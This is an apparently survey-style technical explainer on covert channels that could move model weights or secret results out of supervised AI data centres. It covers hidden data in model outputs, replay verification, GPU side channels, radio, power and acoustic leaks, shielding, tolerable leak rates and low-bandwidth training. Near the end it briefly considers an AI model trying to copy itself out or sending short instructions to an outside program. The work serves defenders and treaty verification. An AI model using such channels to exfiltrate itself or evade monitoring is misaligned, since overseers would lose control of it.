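A tenth of a bit per token sounds harmless, but a large cluster produces an enormous number of tokens. Cankaya and colleagues take 0.5% of 17 bits, round it up to 0.1 bits, and consider 200,000 accelerators that each generate 2,000 tokens per second:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second.

At 40 megabits per second, a terabyte (8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits) would take 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days. Without the rounding, it would take 2.7 days.

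Rinberg and colleagues calculated a longer time, 200 days, for a model of the same size because they assume only one terabyte of output per day. The cluster in the estimate above would produce about 73 terabytes per day, counting 17 bits for each token. Both estimates use essentially the same leak per token.

Cankaya and colleagues describe their figure as a worst case. It assumes that every accelerator runs at full speed day and night and that the attacker controls every answer. The accomplice would also have to collect all those answers, which is hard for a thief when most of them go to ordinary customers, but might be easier for an owner with access to the network outside the building. The attacker must also leak the maximum amount of data through every token without attracting attention. The figure for the leak per token comes from tests on one fairly small model, and a larger one could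 leak more or less.

The table changes two of these assumptions and keeps the rest.

| Accelerators | Share of answers the accomplice receives | Leak | Time to send 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | All | 40 megabits per second | 2.3 days |
| 200,000 | 1% | 400 kilobits per second | 231 days |
| 1,000 | All | 200 kilobits per second | 463 days |
| 72 (one NVL72 rack) | All | 14.4 kilobits per second | 17.6 years |

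A small cluster is therefore much safer for a secret as large as a model's weights, though smaller secrets could leak in far less time. Even the single rack would leak data through its outputs more than seven times as fast as a whole data centre's gateway could through the number of packets in each window (1.9 kilobits per second). Cankaya and colleagues consider the text of the answers by far the largest channel that their gateway leaves open.

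### Making inference exactly repeatable

If honest runs always gave identical results, the verification server wouldn't have to tolerate any mismatches. But when Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab asked the model Qwen3-235B the same question 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, they got 80 different answers. In September 2025 they showed that much of the variation disappears with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size.

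Other developers adopted the idea quickly. According to *Vosti* (2026), a paper on deterministic inference, the widely used inference programs vLLM and SGLang now offer deterministic modes. The Chinese company DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels into its V4 model, supposedly with little loss of speed.

But these modes aren't yet fully deterministic. *Vosti* tested vLLM and SGLang under several conditions that vary on a real server, including the batch size, how the server splits a long prompt, and whether it reuses earlier work on the same opening text. Both programs still produced different logits in some cases. Another condition, whether the model reads a text in one pass or writes it token by token, is especially relevant to replay. Rinberg and colleagues' fast check reads text that the inference server wrote, so it needs kernels that give identical results both ways.

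Deterministic inference can also be slow. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), requiring a deterministic answer to one of 11 requests forced the whole batch to use slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) gets repeatable answers from ordinary fast kernels by controlling the size and shape of each piece of work, partly through padding. It achieved 15 to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant inference on three large models. It works best when every request must be deterministic, which would suit a supervised cluster where any answer might be checked.

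Besides the seed, the Prover would have to record which requests shared a batch, which kernels ran and how the model was split across accelerators. The Verifier would then need the same type of accelerator. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the Verifier could either use such an accelerator without trusting it, by guarding its connections, or imitate its arithmetic in software. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary, because real services use a mixture of accelerators and software.

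Exact replay would still fail if the attacker could choose the seed, because every answer would match its seed while the choice of seed could carry the message. The same applies if the server can discard answers and try new seeds until one gives the output the attacker wants. Rinberg and colleagues therefore require a trusted source of seeds and a limit on retries. Two parties that don't trust each other could probably use jointly generated random numbers as seeds, like those in the Secure Gateway Device.

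### Adding noise to token choices

Cankaya and colleagues also suggest the opposite approach, in which a warden adds random noise. Differences between honest runs affect only the last digits of the logits. The warden could add just enough noise to mask those digits, so that an attacker could no longer use them to steer the choice of token. The noise would be too small to make the answers noticeably worse.

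The warden would have to help generate every token, because each one affects the next. The accelerator would send it the scores of about 50 candidate tokens, and the warden would add the noise, pick a token and send back its number. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would take a few microseconds, compared with about 30 milliseconds to compute the token. At 2,000 tokens per second, each accelerator would send the warden about 400 kilobytes per second. A warden could easily handle that from one accelerator, but 200,000 accelerators would send 80 gigabytes per second in total, so the work would have to be divided among many wardens.

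The paper reports no tests of this idea. A dishonest server could change the scores by more than the noise covers, so the Verifier would still need replay to catch those changes. As with other covert channels, noise would slow the leak but might not stop it.

Rinberg and colleagues mention a simpler change to the inference server. When several tokens are plausible for the same seed, the server could always pick one by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. The verification server would then have fewer alternatives to accept.

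### What replay cannot check

Replay shows that the declared model produced the answer, but it can't detect messages that the model was trained to hide in its answers, because the verification server will reproduce them exactly. Rinberg and colleagues say their scheme doesn't protect against a model that reveals its own weights as intended behaviour. It also wouldn't protect against a model that leaks other information it can read, such as a customer's documents. Detecting such a model would require testing it before approval.

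Replay also accepts each prompt as given, so it can't stop an accomplice from hiding instructions for a secret program in a prompt. The Secure Gateway Device has the same gap. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that a warden could rephrase prompts while keeping their meaning, but this might make the answers worse.

Data centres report temperatures, fan speeds, power use and precise times, which don't come from the model and can't be recalculated afterwards. The Prover could hide a message in the last digits of a temperature reading. Cankaya and colleagues propose rules to limit how much such data may leave. The gateway's hashes cover the readings too, so the Verifier can check whether the Prover has kept to the limit.

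Speculative decoding is a common way to speed up inference in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Some versions accept any token that is likely enough, which would give an attacker more tokens to choose from. Rinberg et al. and Karvonen et al. outline ways to extend their checks to speculative decoding, but neither group tested them.

Neither replay scheme covers training. To check a saved snapshot of the weights, the Verifier would have to repeat all the training since the last trusted snapshot, with the same data in the same order, and small rounding differences could grow with every step. A snapshot can also hide much more data than text can. A snapshot of Llama 3's largest model contains 405 billion numbers. If the Verifier had to accept two possible values for each, one snapshot could hide about 50 gigabytes. Encrypting the snapshot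 for approved storage would protect it from a thief, but an owner who could read the storage would still get the hidden data.

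## Can data leave without using the monitored links?

A warden or an interlock controls only the links it guards. Cankaya and colleagues assume that somebody physically monitors the data centre, and they leave secret communication devices out of scope. Someone smuggling data could avoid the guarded links by passing the data to another job through hardware that both jobs use, or by sending it out of the building as a physical signal, such as radio or sound.

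### Jobs that share hardware

Two programs on the same chip compete for its memory and internal connections, so each affects the other's speed. They can use this for the kind of signalling Lampson described, even if they have no approved channel between them.

When two customers' jobs share a chip, data can leave by a route the authority never approved. For example, if one job is allowed to send data only to closed storage and the other is allowed to send answers to the internet, the first customer's data can reach the internet through the second job.

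Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature lets operators divide an accelerator into isolated slices for different customers. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reports a gap in this isolation on Nvidia's GH200, which combines an accelerator with a CPU. The GH200 counts how often the accelerator uses each part of the CPU's memory, so that it can move the most-used data closer to the accelerator. All the slices share these counters, so activity in one slice can affect another. Programs in separate slices used this effect to exchange about 8,500 bits per second, with 1.5% of the bits wrong.

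At that rate, sending a 256-bit key would take 0.03 seconds and sending 810 gigabytes of weights would take about 24 years. But an owner could divide the weights among many accelerators, and a thousand pairs of programs working in parallel could send them in about nine days.

Nvidia acknowledged the findings but said it doesn't consider them a security issue, arguing that the leak is coarse and that customers who don't trust each other don't share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack doesn't need a shared NVLink. The argument about coarseness is stronger for accidental leaks, which may reveal little about a job, than for deliberate ones, because a sender can encode any data in a coarse signal.

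GPU slices do block some channels. *PolicySniff* (2026) tested whether a program could infer what an AI agent was doing from the timing of its work on a shared GPU. A program in a neighbouring slice detected no activity. On a fully shared GPU the method worked, but measuring continuously made the agent's work take almost five times as long, which an operator would probably notice.

Links between accelerators can leak data in the same way. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) sent about 70 kilobits per second between programs that ran on different accelerators and shared an NVLink connection. They tested Nvidia's P100 and V100, which are several generations old, and left systems with NVLink switches, such as the NVL72, for future work.

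The researchers also found that hiding performance data gives only partial protection. In one test, a spy program tried to work out which of 50 cartoon characters another user was rendering. When it could read the NVLink traffic counters only once per second, it still scored over 40%, compared with 2% for guessing. With no access to the counters, it scored over 83% by timing its own transfers.

Giving each job its own hardware is more reliable, because no other program is there to receive the signal. Graphcore's ITX, for example, gives each job a whole accelerator, but that may not be enough if the jobs still share a host. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) reports reliable signalling at 20 to 50 bits per second between separate GPUs whose only connection was the host's memory. At that rate, a 256-bit key would take 5 to 13 seconds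 to send.

A supervisor would therefore do better to assign each customer whole servers or racks. This has little downside when a model fills a rack anyway, but it wastes capacity on customers who need only part of a server or rack.

The operator must also clear the hardware between jobs, or one job can leave a message for the next. Wiping the memory isn't enough on the GH200, because the counters keep their values after a program ends. Where customers must share a chip, Nazaraliyev and colleagues recommend giving each slice its own counters and separating the slices' use of the driver.

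### Signals through air, metal, water and cables

*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), surveys the physical routes by which data could leave a data centre. In its scenario, the owner is a covert adversary who has agreed to monitoring, and inspectors can install equipment and search the building. The inspectors aim to limit leaks to a few kilobits per second rather than eliminate them.

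Some physical channels need only software, because ordinary computers give off signals that depend on what they are doing. Others need transmitters hidden in the hardware. The rates in the table are published figures, except those marked as estimates.

| Route | Rate with ordinary hardware | Rate with hidden equipment | Proposed defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 300 kilobits per second at very close range, 100 through 15 cm of concrete | No figure given | Metal enclosure, jamming, sensors |
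| Power cables | 1 kilobit per second at the computer's cable | Several megabits per second (estimate) | Filters, added noise |
| Magnetic fields | 40 bits per second at 1.5 m, through a metal cage | 100 bits per second through 1 mm of aluminium | None, because the channel is so slow |
| Sound in air | No figure given | 800 kilobits per second at 0.7 m, 180 at 6 m | Metal enclosure, jamming, sensors |
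| Sound in solids | No figure given | 17 megabits per second through 6 cm of steel | Gaps between racks, soft mountings |
| Cooling water | No figure given | 4 megabits per second through layers of steel and water | A break in the water column |
| Hidden fibre | None | Megabits per second when the fibre only senses vibrations (estimate) | Search, or conversion of all light signals at the boundary |

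Most of these figures come from MIRI's survey. The radio result used the memory of ordinary desktop computers, so accelerators might transmit better or worse, though they certainly emit radio signals. *Kraken* (2026) measured signals from an Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming GPU, at 25 cm, and at 1 m through glass. The signal was much stronger at the memory's frequency than at the core's.

Power signals fade quickly as they travel through a building. *PowerHammer* (2018) achieved 1,000 bits per second with a probe on the computer's own power cable, but only 10 at the floor's electrical panel. *Bit2Watt* (2026) sent 100 bits per second by varying a GPU's workload to change its power use.

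Data can also leave as light or radio signals. *SmartAttack* (2025), a paper on leaking data through smartwatches, describes an earlier experiment in which a computer signalled with its hard drive's indicator light, and another in which a nearby phone picked up a computer's radio emissions. An employee's phone or watch could therefore receive the data, even if it never connects to the data centre's network.

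The fastest route may be an employee carrying out a storage drive. Removing 810 gigabytes once a day averages about 75 megabits per second, more than any published rate in the table.

MIRI argues that there are few enough independent kinds of physical channel to cover them all. It calls this a strong claim and invites readers to challenge it. Given Lampson's doubts about such lists, the defences should probably allow for channels nobody has thought of.

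### How noise limits the rate

The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest rate at which a signal can carry data through noise:

C = B log<sub>2</sub>(1 + SNR).

C is the rate in bits per second. B is the bandwidth in hertz, the width of the range of frequencies the signal uses. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the signal's power divided by the noise's power at the receiver. If the two powers are equal, the SNR is 1 and log<sub>2</sub> 2 = 1, so a signal with a bandwidth of 1 gigahertz (GHz) could carry up to 1 gigabit per second. Heat and magnetic fields are slow channels because only low frequencies get through, which makes B small.

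Engineers express power ratios in decibels (dB). Every 10 dB is a factor of ten, so 20 dB is a factor of 100 and 60 dB is a factor of a million.

Suppose the inspectors want to hold a 1 GHz band to 1 kilobit per second. Then

log<sub>2</sub>(1 + SNR) = 1,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.000001,

SNR = 2<sup>0.000001</sup> − 1 ≈ 0.0000007.

The signal must be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise, or 62 dB below it. When a signal is this weak, its maximum data rate is almost proportional to the signal-to-noise ratio. If the inspectors can only get the signal 42 dB below the noise, the maximum data rate rises to about 100 kilobits per second.

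MIRI reports that some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by about 100 dB at frequencies from 100 MHz to 10 GHz. That figure measures how much of the signal is lost in the wall, whereas the 62 dB the inspectors need compares the remaining signal with the noise at the receiver, so 100 dB of loss is not necessarily more than they need.

For example, a hidden transmitter might transmit at one milliwatt, like a weak Bluetooth device. After a loss of 100 dB, 10<sup>−13</sup> watts would get out. At room temperature, the unavoidable thermal noise across a 1 GHz band is about 4 × 10<sup>−12</sup> watts, so the signal would be only 16 dB below the noise. The theoretical limit on its data rate would be about 36 megabits per second.

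This calculation assumes a perfect receiver that catches everything that escapes, so a real receiver would do much worse. Still, the calculation shows that 100 dB of shielding can't guarantee a limit of 1 kilobit per second. To guarantee that limit, the transmitter's power would have to be below about 28 billionths of a watt, so the other defences have to make a stronger signal too risky to use.

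### Shielding, jamming and listening

MIRI's example design puts a sheet-metal enclosure around each group of eight NVL72 racks. Openings for air, water and cables have at least two right-angle bends, since radio waves and ultrasound lose power at corners. Inside, jammers aim radio noise at the racks, and metal sheets separate neighbouring racks. Antennas monitor for unexpected signals.

The jammers would normally drown out the signals the antennas are meant to detect. Inspectors could either switch the jammers off briefly at times the owner can't predict, or subtract the jamming noise, which they know because they generated it. Ordinary radio equipment has already reduced such noise by 39 dB, a factor of about 8,000.

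MIRI combines shielding and jamming in one formula. If P<sub>signal</sub> is the strongest signal that an owner could send undetected, a is the fraction that gets through the shielding, and P<sub>jamming</sub> is the power of the noise, then

SNR ≤ P<sub>signal</sub> × a / P<sub>jamming</sub>.

This assumes that the shielding weakens the signal but not the noise. That could be true between two racks, where a metal sheet weakens the signal and a jammer aims noise directly at the receiving rack. But the outer wall weakens the jammers' noise as much as the signal, so the shielding hinders a receiver outside much less than the formula suggests. With a one-watt jammer and a one-milliwatt transmitter inside, the noise outside would be about 1,000 times as strong as the signal, and the theoretical limit on the data rate would be about 1.4 megabits per second. The inspectors would also need jammers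 outside the wall, or antennas that could detect the transmitter at far lower power.

Enclosures of this quality exist for ordinary server racks. ETS-Lindgren's *5260 Shielded Rack Enclosure (SRE)* (2026) claims up to 100 dB of shielding at 10 GHz. For another rack enclosure, the company claims 80 dB over much of the radio range but only 60 dB at 10 GHz (ETS-Lindgren, 2026). These are the maker's own figures. AI racks are harder to enclose because the accelerators in an NVL72 alone can give off about 86 kilowatts of heat, and the air, water and thick cables all need openings in the wall. MIRI therefore proposes a cheaper enclosure that relies on the other defences to compensate for its weaker shielding.

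Power cables are particularly hard to secure because a filter has to let the mains current through. MIRI says that commercial filters typically also let through frequencies of a few kilohertz. It calculates that data could therefore leak at 10 to 67 kilobits per second per cable, or 640 kilobits to 4.3 megabits per second across the 64 cables that supply eight racks. Adding noise could reduce the rate to tens of bits per second per cable. At 20 bits per second each, the 64 cables would still leak about 1.3 kilobits per second in total.

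The defences against sound are mostly mechanical. Air gaps and soft mountings keep vibrations from passing between racks or into the floor. The cooling water would fall through air into a tank inside the enclosure, to stop sound from travelling along it. The tank would be transparent so that nobody could hide a cable in it.

Inspectors could convert every light signal in the optical fibres to an electrical one and back at the boundary, producing new light as the Secure Gateway Device would. Alternatively, they could monitor the fibres with optical splitters and keep secret which signals their sensors can detect, so an owner would never know whether a hidden signal would go unnoticed.

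The SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, calls for some of the same protection: radio shielding and separate power conditioning around rooms that hold secrets, and no wireless devices inside. Racks that hold a protected model's weights would need the kind of enclosure that achieves 100 dB of shielding. The company's own security chief would certify the rooms, so these rules, like the rest of the standard, wouldn't restrain the company.

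### Searching for hidden transmitters

Owners who can hide equipment have far faster channels than those who use ordinary hardware, so inspectors also have to search. Their chance of success follows the same formula as the random checks of records, with p now the fraction of racks that contain hidden equipment and n the number of racks checked:

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>,

provided that each check finds whatever is there.

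A data centre with 200,000 accelerators has about 2,800 racks, or 350 enclosures. Suppose the owner hides a transmitter in one rack in every enclosure, so p is 1/8. Checking ten racks would catch the owner 74% of the time. If a check finds only half of the transmitters, the figure falls to 48%. An owner with just one transmitter in the whole data centre would have only about a 0.4% chance of being caught.

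Random searches are therefore much better at preventing large-scale cheating than at finding a single leak. One transmitter could send out a key or the results of a small job, but it could send out data from other enclosures only if that data first reached it over monitored links.

More thorough searches require more resources. Inspectors could look over most of the enclosures and measure how much radio noise escapes. Opening a server interrupts its work but could reveal an undeclared drive. X-rays can show differences from a reference design. Inspectors could also take hardware apart destructively in their own laboratory, where they would have as much time as they need.

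Even a teardown might miss a transmitter that a state had built into an ordinary-looking component. MIRI is unsure whether attackers or inspectors would have the advantage. It hopes that intelligence services would know where to look, but admits that this is only intuition.

### Does it cost less than 1%?

MIRI estimates that the parts for each enclosure would cost $35,000 to $150,000, assuming mass production for data centres worldwide. This would add about 0.1 to 0.5% to the $32 million cost of eight racks at $4 million each. The estimate comes from a three-week study of published work, and MIRI marks it as work in progress.

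The cost of the power filters is especially uncertain because manufacturers now make most of them by hand, to order. For the low end of its range, MIRI doubled the combined cost of the main components to allow for assembly and testing.

The figure also excludes the cost of guards and inspections. In the data centre with 2,800 racks, the parts would cost roughly $12 million to $52 million. Destroying ten racks in one inspection would cost $40 million, or another 0.36% of the cluster's price. If the parts cost $52 million, two such inspections would bring the total to about 1.2% of that price. Inspectors could reduce this cost by destroying only cheap components that make good hiding places.

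Training clusters may cost more to protect because far more data passes between enclosures. MIRI says converting all of their optical signals could cost a single-digit percentage of the servers' price. The claim of less than 1% is therefore plausible for the parts in a cluster that serves customers, but it does not cover the cost of running the whole system.

### What the owner could still try

The owner may have built the data centre long before the inspectors arrived. MIRI notes that the building's structure, where a thin fibre could run through a wall or floor, is harder to check against a design than standard server parts are. The owner might also tunnel under the racks and drill into them from below, so MIRI suggests placing a plate of tempered glass under each rack, which would shatter if somebody drilled into it.

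Repairs provide regular opportunities to carry data out. Staff have to open enclosures, bring in spare parts and take broken ones away, and a supposedly broken drive could be full of data. Inspectors would need to watch this work and either wipe storage before it leaves or keep it. The owner could also try to bribe or mislead the guards, which is why MIRI suggests using teams from several organisations that monitor one another.

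Small leaks also add up. If each of 350 enclosures leaked 5 kilobits per second, the data centre would leak about 1.75 megabits per second, enough to send 810 gigabytes in 43 days. The owner would have to collect all those signals without anyone noticing, but owning the building would make that easier.

An owner might also have a legitimate reason to object to the antennas. *Kraken* examines how an eavesdropper could use a GPU's radio emissions to recover a model's weights, and an inspector's antenna inside the enclosure would be well placed to pick up those emissions. The two sides would have to agree on what the antennas may record and who may see the recordings.

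MIRI expects the parties to an agreement to build a prototype and have a team attack it before they rely on the design. NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994) shows how part of that test could work. Testers put a transmitter on one side of the wall and a receiver on the other. They measure how much the signal weakens around doors, air ducts, filters and joints, and the lowest reading counts as the result for the whole enclosure. Power filters must run at full load for ten hours before testing. For AI racks, the testers should repeat the measurements with the accelerators and cooling at full power, and again after months of repairs.

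The attackers should also try to signal with software alone on real accelerators, since the fastest published radio rate comes from desktop memory. Then they should hide transmitters in some racks without telling the inspectors which ones. The share the inspectors find would replace the assumption that every check succeeds. The rate at which the remaining transmitters send data out would show whether a few kilobits per second is realistic. Firm quotes from filter manufacturers would remove much of the uncertainty about the price.

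## How much leakage can be tolerated?

MIRI would accept leakage of a few kilobits per second. That is far too slow for stealing a large model, but an encryption key would leak in a fraction of a second, so the tolerable rate depends on the size of the secret. It also depends on the adversary, because a thief may be able to wait for years, while an owner bound by a treaty may be unable to risk being caught even once.

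| Payload | Size | At 1 bit/s | At 5 kbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s | At 40 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 bits | 4.3 minutes | 0.05 seconds | under 1 millisecond | under 1 millisecond |
| Page of text (3,000 characters) | 3 kilobytes | 6.7 hours | 5 seconds | 0.02 seconds | under 1 millisecond |
| Small fine-tuning update | 20 megabytes | 5 years | 9 hours | 2.7 minutes | 4 seconds |
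| Model with 70 billion parameters, 8 bits each | 70 gigabytes | 17,700 years | 3.5 years | 6.5 days | 3.9 hours |
| Large model's weights | 1 terabyte | 250,000 years | 51 years | 93 days | 2.3 days |

Fine-tuning adapts a trained model to a new task. A common method stores the change as a small separate set of numbers, here 10 million of them at two bytes each.

Cankaya and colleagues calculated the highest rate as a worst case for messages hidden in a large cluster's answers. Two hundred enclosures that each leaked 5 kilobits per second would together leak 1 megabit per second.

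No single limit suits every row. A supervisor would have to hold the leakage rate to one bit every five days for the key to take as long to leak as the 70-billion-parameter model does at 5 kilobits per second.

Leaking a small amount of data can also expose a much larger amount. Encrypted snapshots of a model go to ordinary storage, where a thief may be able to copy them at full speed. If a program on the accelerator can read the key to those snapshots, it only has to leak the key's 256 bits for the thief to decrypt them. No practical rate limit would prevent a leak that small, so the supervisor has to keep the key where the program can't read it.

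### The Defense Department's thresholds

The US Defense Department set thresholds for covert channels in its criteria for evaluating secure computers, first published in 1983 and known as the Orange Book. In the section *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, it classed a bandwidth above 100 bits per second as high because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. The department thought it inappropriate to call a system secure if it could leak data as fast as a common device normally output data.

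Channels below 1 bit per second were acceptable in most settings. Many were part of a system's basic design, and slowing them further could be expensive or make the computer worse for its legitimate users. Where possible, the system also had to be able to record the use of any channel faster than 0.1 bits per second, so that administrators could find and stop a serious leak.

A decade later, the department's *Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) admitted that no specific policy justified the limits of 1 and 0.1 bits per second. It argued that the limit should depend on the threat, and gave two examples.

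One system holds up to 10,000 satellite images of crops, each about 2 million bits. Through a channel of 10,000 bits per second, a spy could copy about 18 images per hour, less than 0.2% of the collection. Copying them all would take more than three weeks, and auditors would very probably notice a channel in use for that long. Gligor would therefore accept 10,000 bits per second or more.

The other system generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for about eight hours. At 0.1 bits per second, a key would leak in less than 11 minutes. Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second, so that each key expires before all of it has leaked. His two limits differ by a factor of five million.

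Replacing keys more often would have a similar effect to slowing the leak, but it would protect only future messages. An eavesdropper who has recorded earlier traffic can still decrypt it once the rest of the old key has leaked.

Gligor also considers who could receive the leak. He thinks 1,000 to 10,000 bits per second may be acceptable in a system that handles only Secret and Top Secret information, if nothing can leak to anyone below the Secret level. By the same reasoning, a leak between two closed clusters in one guarded building could be less serious than a leak to the internet.

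Proctor and Neumann (1992) argued in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* that many applications should not tolerate even slow covert channels. An accelerator that serves customers could hardly meet that standard, because its answers have to be sent outside the facility.

A channel with a low average leakage rate can still leak a short secret. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) describes a channel that takes one unit of time to send its first bit, two for the second, four for the third and so on. Its long-run capacity is zero, yet it delivers four bits without error in 15 units. The paper proposes a "small message criterion", which would specify how many bits may leak, in how much time and how accurately.

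A supervisor that averages its limit over a period, as Petrie and colleagues suggested for small clusters, could let a program send data in bursts. An average of 5 kilobits per second allows 54 megabytes per day. If a program can use the whole day's allowance at once, it could send the 20-megabyte update in seconds instead of nine hours.

### Limits on outbound bandwidth

Anthropic already limits outgoing traffic to protect its models. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists "egress bandwidth controls" among the security measures the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company designed these measures to stop non-state attackers from stealing model weights.

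In its announcement, Anthropic explained that the size of the weights helps the defender, because stealing them causes unusual traffic that security systems can detect and block. It expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had seriously compromised its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out undetected, so the limits were evidently not that low yet.

The SL5 Standard's hardware limit on data leaving the protected area is meant to work even if nobody notices the theft. Thiergart and colleagues would base the rate on the size of the model and the attackers the company expects. In its simplest form, the calculation is

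maximum rate = size of the weights / time the theft must take.

If the weights take up a terabyte and stealing them must take at least a year, the maximum tolerable leakage rate is 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits divided by 31.5 million seconds, or about 250 kilobits per second.

Normal traffic has to fit under the same limit. At about 17 bits per token and with no extra data, 250 kilobits per second would carry about 15,000 tokens per second. Cankaya and colleagues assume that one accelerator generates 2,000 tokens per second, so eight accelerators would exceed the limit. A public chatbot running on thousands of accelerators couldn't operate under it.

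Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave the protected area. This condition is more realistic for their main use case, a company that uses its best model largely to automate its own research. They suggest that the company could reduce the traffic by moving systems that need a lot of data inside the protected area or by removing the model's reasoning from its answers. The model could also send out only a plan for an experiment, which a less capable model outside would carry out.

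Compression weakens the limit because a thief doesn't need an exact copy. Many models still work well with their weights rounded from 16 bits to 4. If the terabyte is stored at 16 bits, this shrinks it to 250 gigabytes and cuts the time needed to steal it from a year to three months. The company should therefore base the limit on the smallest version worth stealing. In this example, that lowers the limit to about 63 kilobits per second.

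The saving is much greater if the secret model is a fine-tuned version of one that anybody can download, because the thief then needs to steal only the difference between them. If the model is 70 gigabytes and the difference is 20 megabytes, the thief needs 1/3,500 as much data.

*Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) describes Anthropic's limits as a way to prevent theft of the entire weights. These limits would do little to protect a new training method that can be described on one page. Thiergart and colleagues say such research also needs protection, as do outputs that a rival could use to train an imitation.

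A patient thief could also stay well below the limit to avoid triggering an alarm. At 25 kilobits per second, a tenth of the limit, the compressed terabyte would take two and a half years to steal. The model might be obsolete by then, so the company needs the theft to take longer than the model stays valuable.

### Hidden work with a short answer

An owner who wants to hide work may not need to send out any weights. Cankaya and colleagues think the remaining risk is a secret computation whose result is short enough to leak through a slow channel. For example, an owner might use thousands of accelerators for a month to find out which of eight training methods works best. The answer takes only three bits, so even faked hardware failures, at about a kilobit per day, could leak it within minutes.

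A slow channel could also support secret use of a model. At 17 bits per token, 5 kilobits per second would carry about 290 tokens per second, or 25 million per day. That is far too little for a large commercial service, but enough for a government to get answers to thousands of secret questions a day.

MIRI considers a few kilobits per second "borderline useless" for covert distributed inference, where separate groups of accelerators work on the same answer. This seems right if the groups have to exchange intermediate results from the model's calculations. For a model like Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, that could mean passing about 8,000 numbers per token. At one byte each, they would take 13 seconds to send at that rate. But the owner can usually avoid splitting the model, because a modern rack has room for more than two copies of even the largest models, as MIRI also notes.

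MIRI suggests periodically wiping the accelerators' memory as an additional defence. This would remove an undeclared model, and reloading one with 70 billion parameters through a 5-kilobit-per-second channel would take three and a half years. The owner could avoid the wait by hiding a drive with a copy of the model inside the enclosure, or by putting secret questions to a declared model.

Slowing the channel further would not solve this problem, since some useful answers are only a few bits long. Cankaya and colleagues say inspectors also need to check what the accelerators are doing. Inspectors could tap the links between accelerators, or compare the declared work with the amount the cluster could have done.

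### Training across separated clusters

MIRI also says that a few kilobits per second are useless for synchronous data-parallel training, in which clusters train copies of a model and combine their gradients after every batch. The claim is clearly correct for this method. A 70-billion-parameter model has 70 billion gradients, and at one byte each, a single exchange at 5 kilobits per second would take three and a half years.

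However, an owner could choose a method that needs less communication. MIRI itself says that an attacker could manage with far less bandwidth, with a moderate loss of efficiency.

Researchers have developed such methods to train models over ordinary internet connections. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, each cluster trains alone for hundreds of batches and then shares the overall change in its weights. *Streaming DiLoCo* (2025) describes a version that compresses these changes and sends them in parts while training continues. The paper reports similar quality with about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

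*Communication Efficient LLM Pre-training with SparseLoCo* (2025) describes a method that reduces communication further by sending only the largest 1 to 3% of the changes and rounding each to two bits. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that participants trained over the internet with SparseLoCo.

For a 70-billion-parameter model, 1% of the changes is 700 million numbers. Their values take 1.4 billion bits, and specifying which weights they belong to takes at least another 5.7 billion. Sending about 7 billion bits would take 16 days at 5 kilobits per second, two hours at 1 megabit per second and three minutes at 40 megabits per second.

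If a batch takes ten seconds, each cluster would train alone for about 140,000 batches during those 16 days, compared with hundreds between exchanges in DiLoCo. A three-month run would allow only five exchanges. MIRI's claim therefore seems right for a model of this size and a single link of 5 kilobits per second, even with the newer methods.

The claim is weaker for small models. A model with a billion parameters would need only about 100 million bits per exchange, which would take less than six hours to send at 5 kilobits per second.

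It is also weaker if the owner has many hidden links. Suppose two clusters each fill 175 enclosures, and each enclosure can leak 5 kilobits per second. Working in parallel, the enclosures could exchange the 70-billion-parameter model's changes in a little over two hours, the time it takes to train on about 800 batches. DiLoCo already handles gaps between exchanges close to that long. Inspectors therefore need to limit the total leak between clusters as well as the leak from each enclosure.

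Thiergart and colleagues speculate that companies following the SL5 Standard could jointly train a model across several sites by reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), though more slowly, if staff carried encrypted drives between the sites once a day to combine gradients. An owner who could smuggle drives past the guards could combine gradients on the same schedule.

### One success against one mistake

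A thief needs to succeed only once, and discovering the theft afterwards doesn't undo it, so every day of leaking adds to the owner's risk. By contrast, MIRI assumes that a covert adversary loses if inspectors catch it once.

The formula for random checks of records also applies here, with days in place of checks. Suppose inspectors have a 0.1% chance of noticing the leak each day. Sending the 70-billion-parameter model at 5 kilobits per second takes 1,296 days, so they would have a 73% chance of catching the owner. At 1 megabit per second, the transfer would take 6.5 days and the chance would be less than 1%. Slowing the leak can make even weak monitoring effective against large transfers, but it makes almost no difference for a key, which takes a fraction of a second to send at either rate.

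This explains why MIRI is willing to leave some slow channels open, but the argument assumes that detection has consequences. An owner could blame a strange signal on a faulty component. Gligor points out that auditors generally can't tell from their records what has leaked, or even whether it was information or noise, because the sender can encrypt the information first. A government might also decide that one secret result was worth the political consequences, especially if it already planned to leave the treaty.

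Thiergart and colleagues treat an AI model trying to copy itself out of a data centre as a form of insider threat, though their first draft has no defences specifically against it. A bandwidth limit would slow the copying as much as any other theft of weights, but it would do much less to stop the model from sending short instructions to a program outside.

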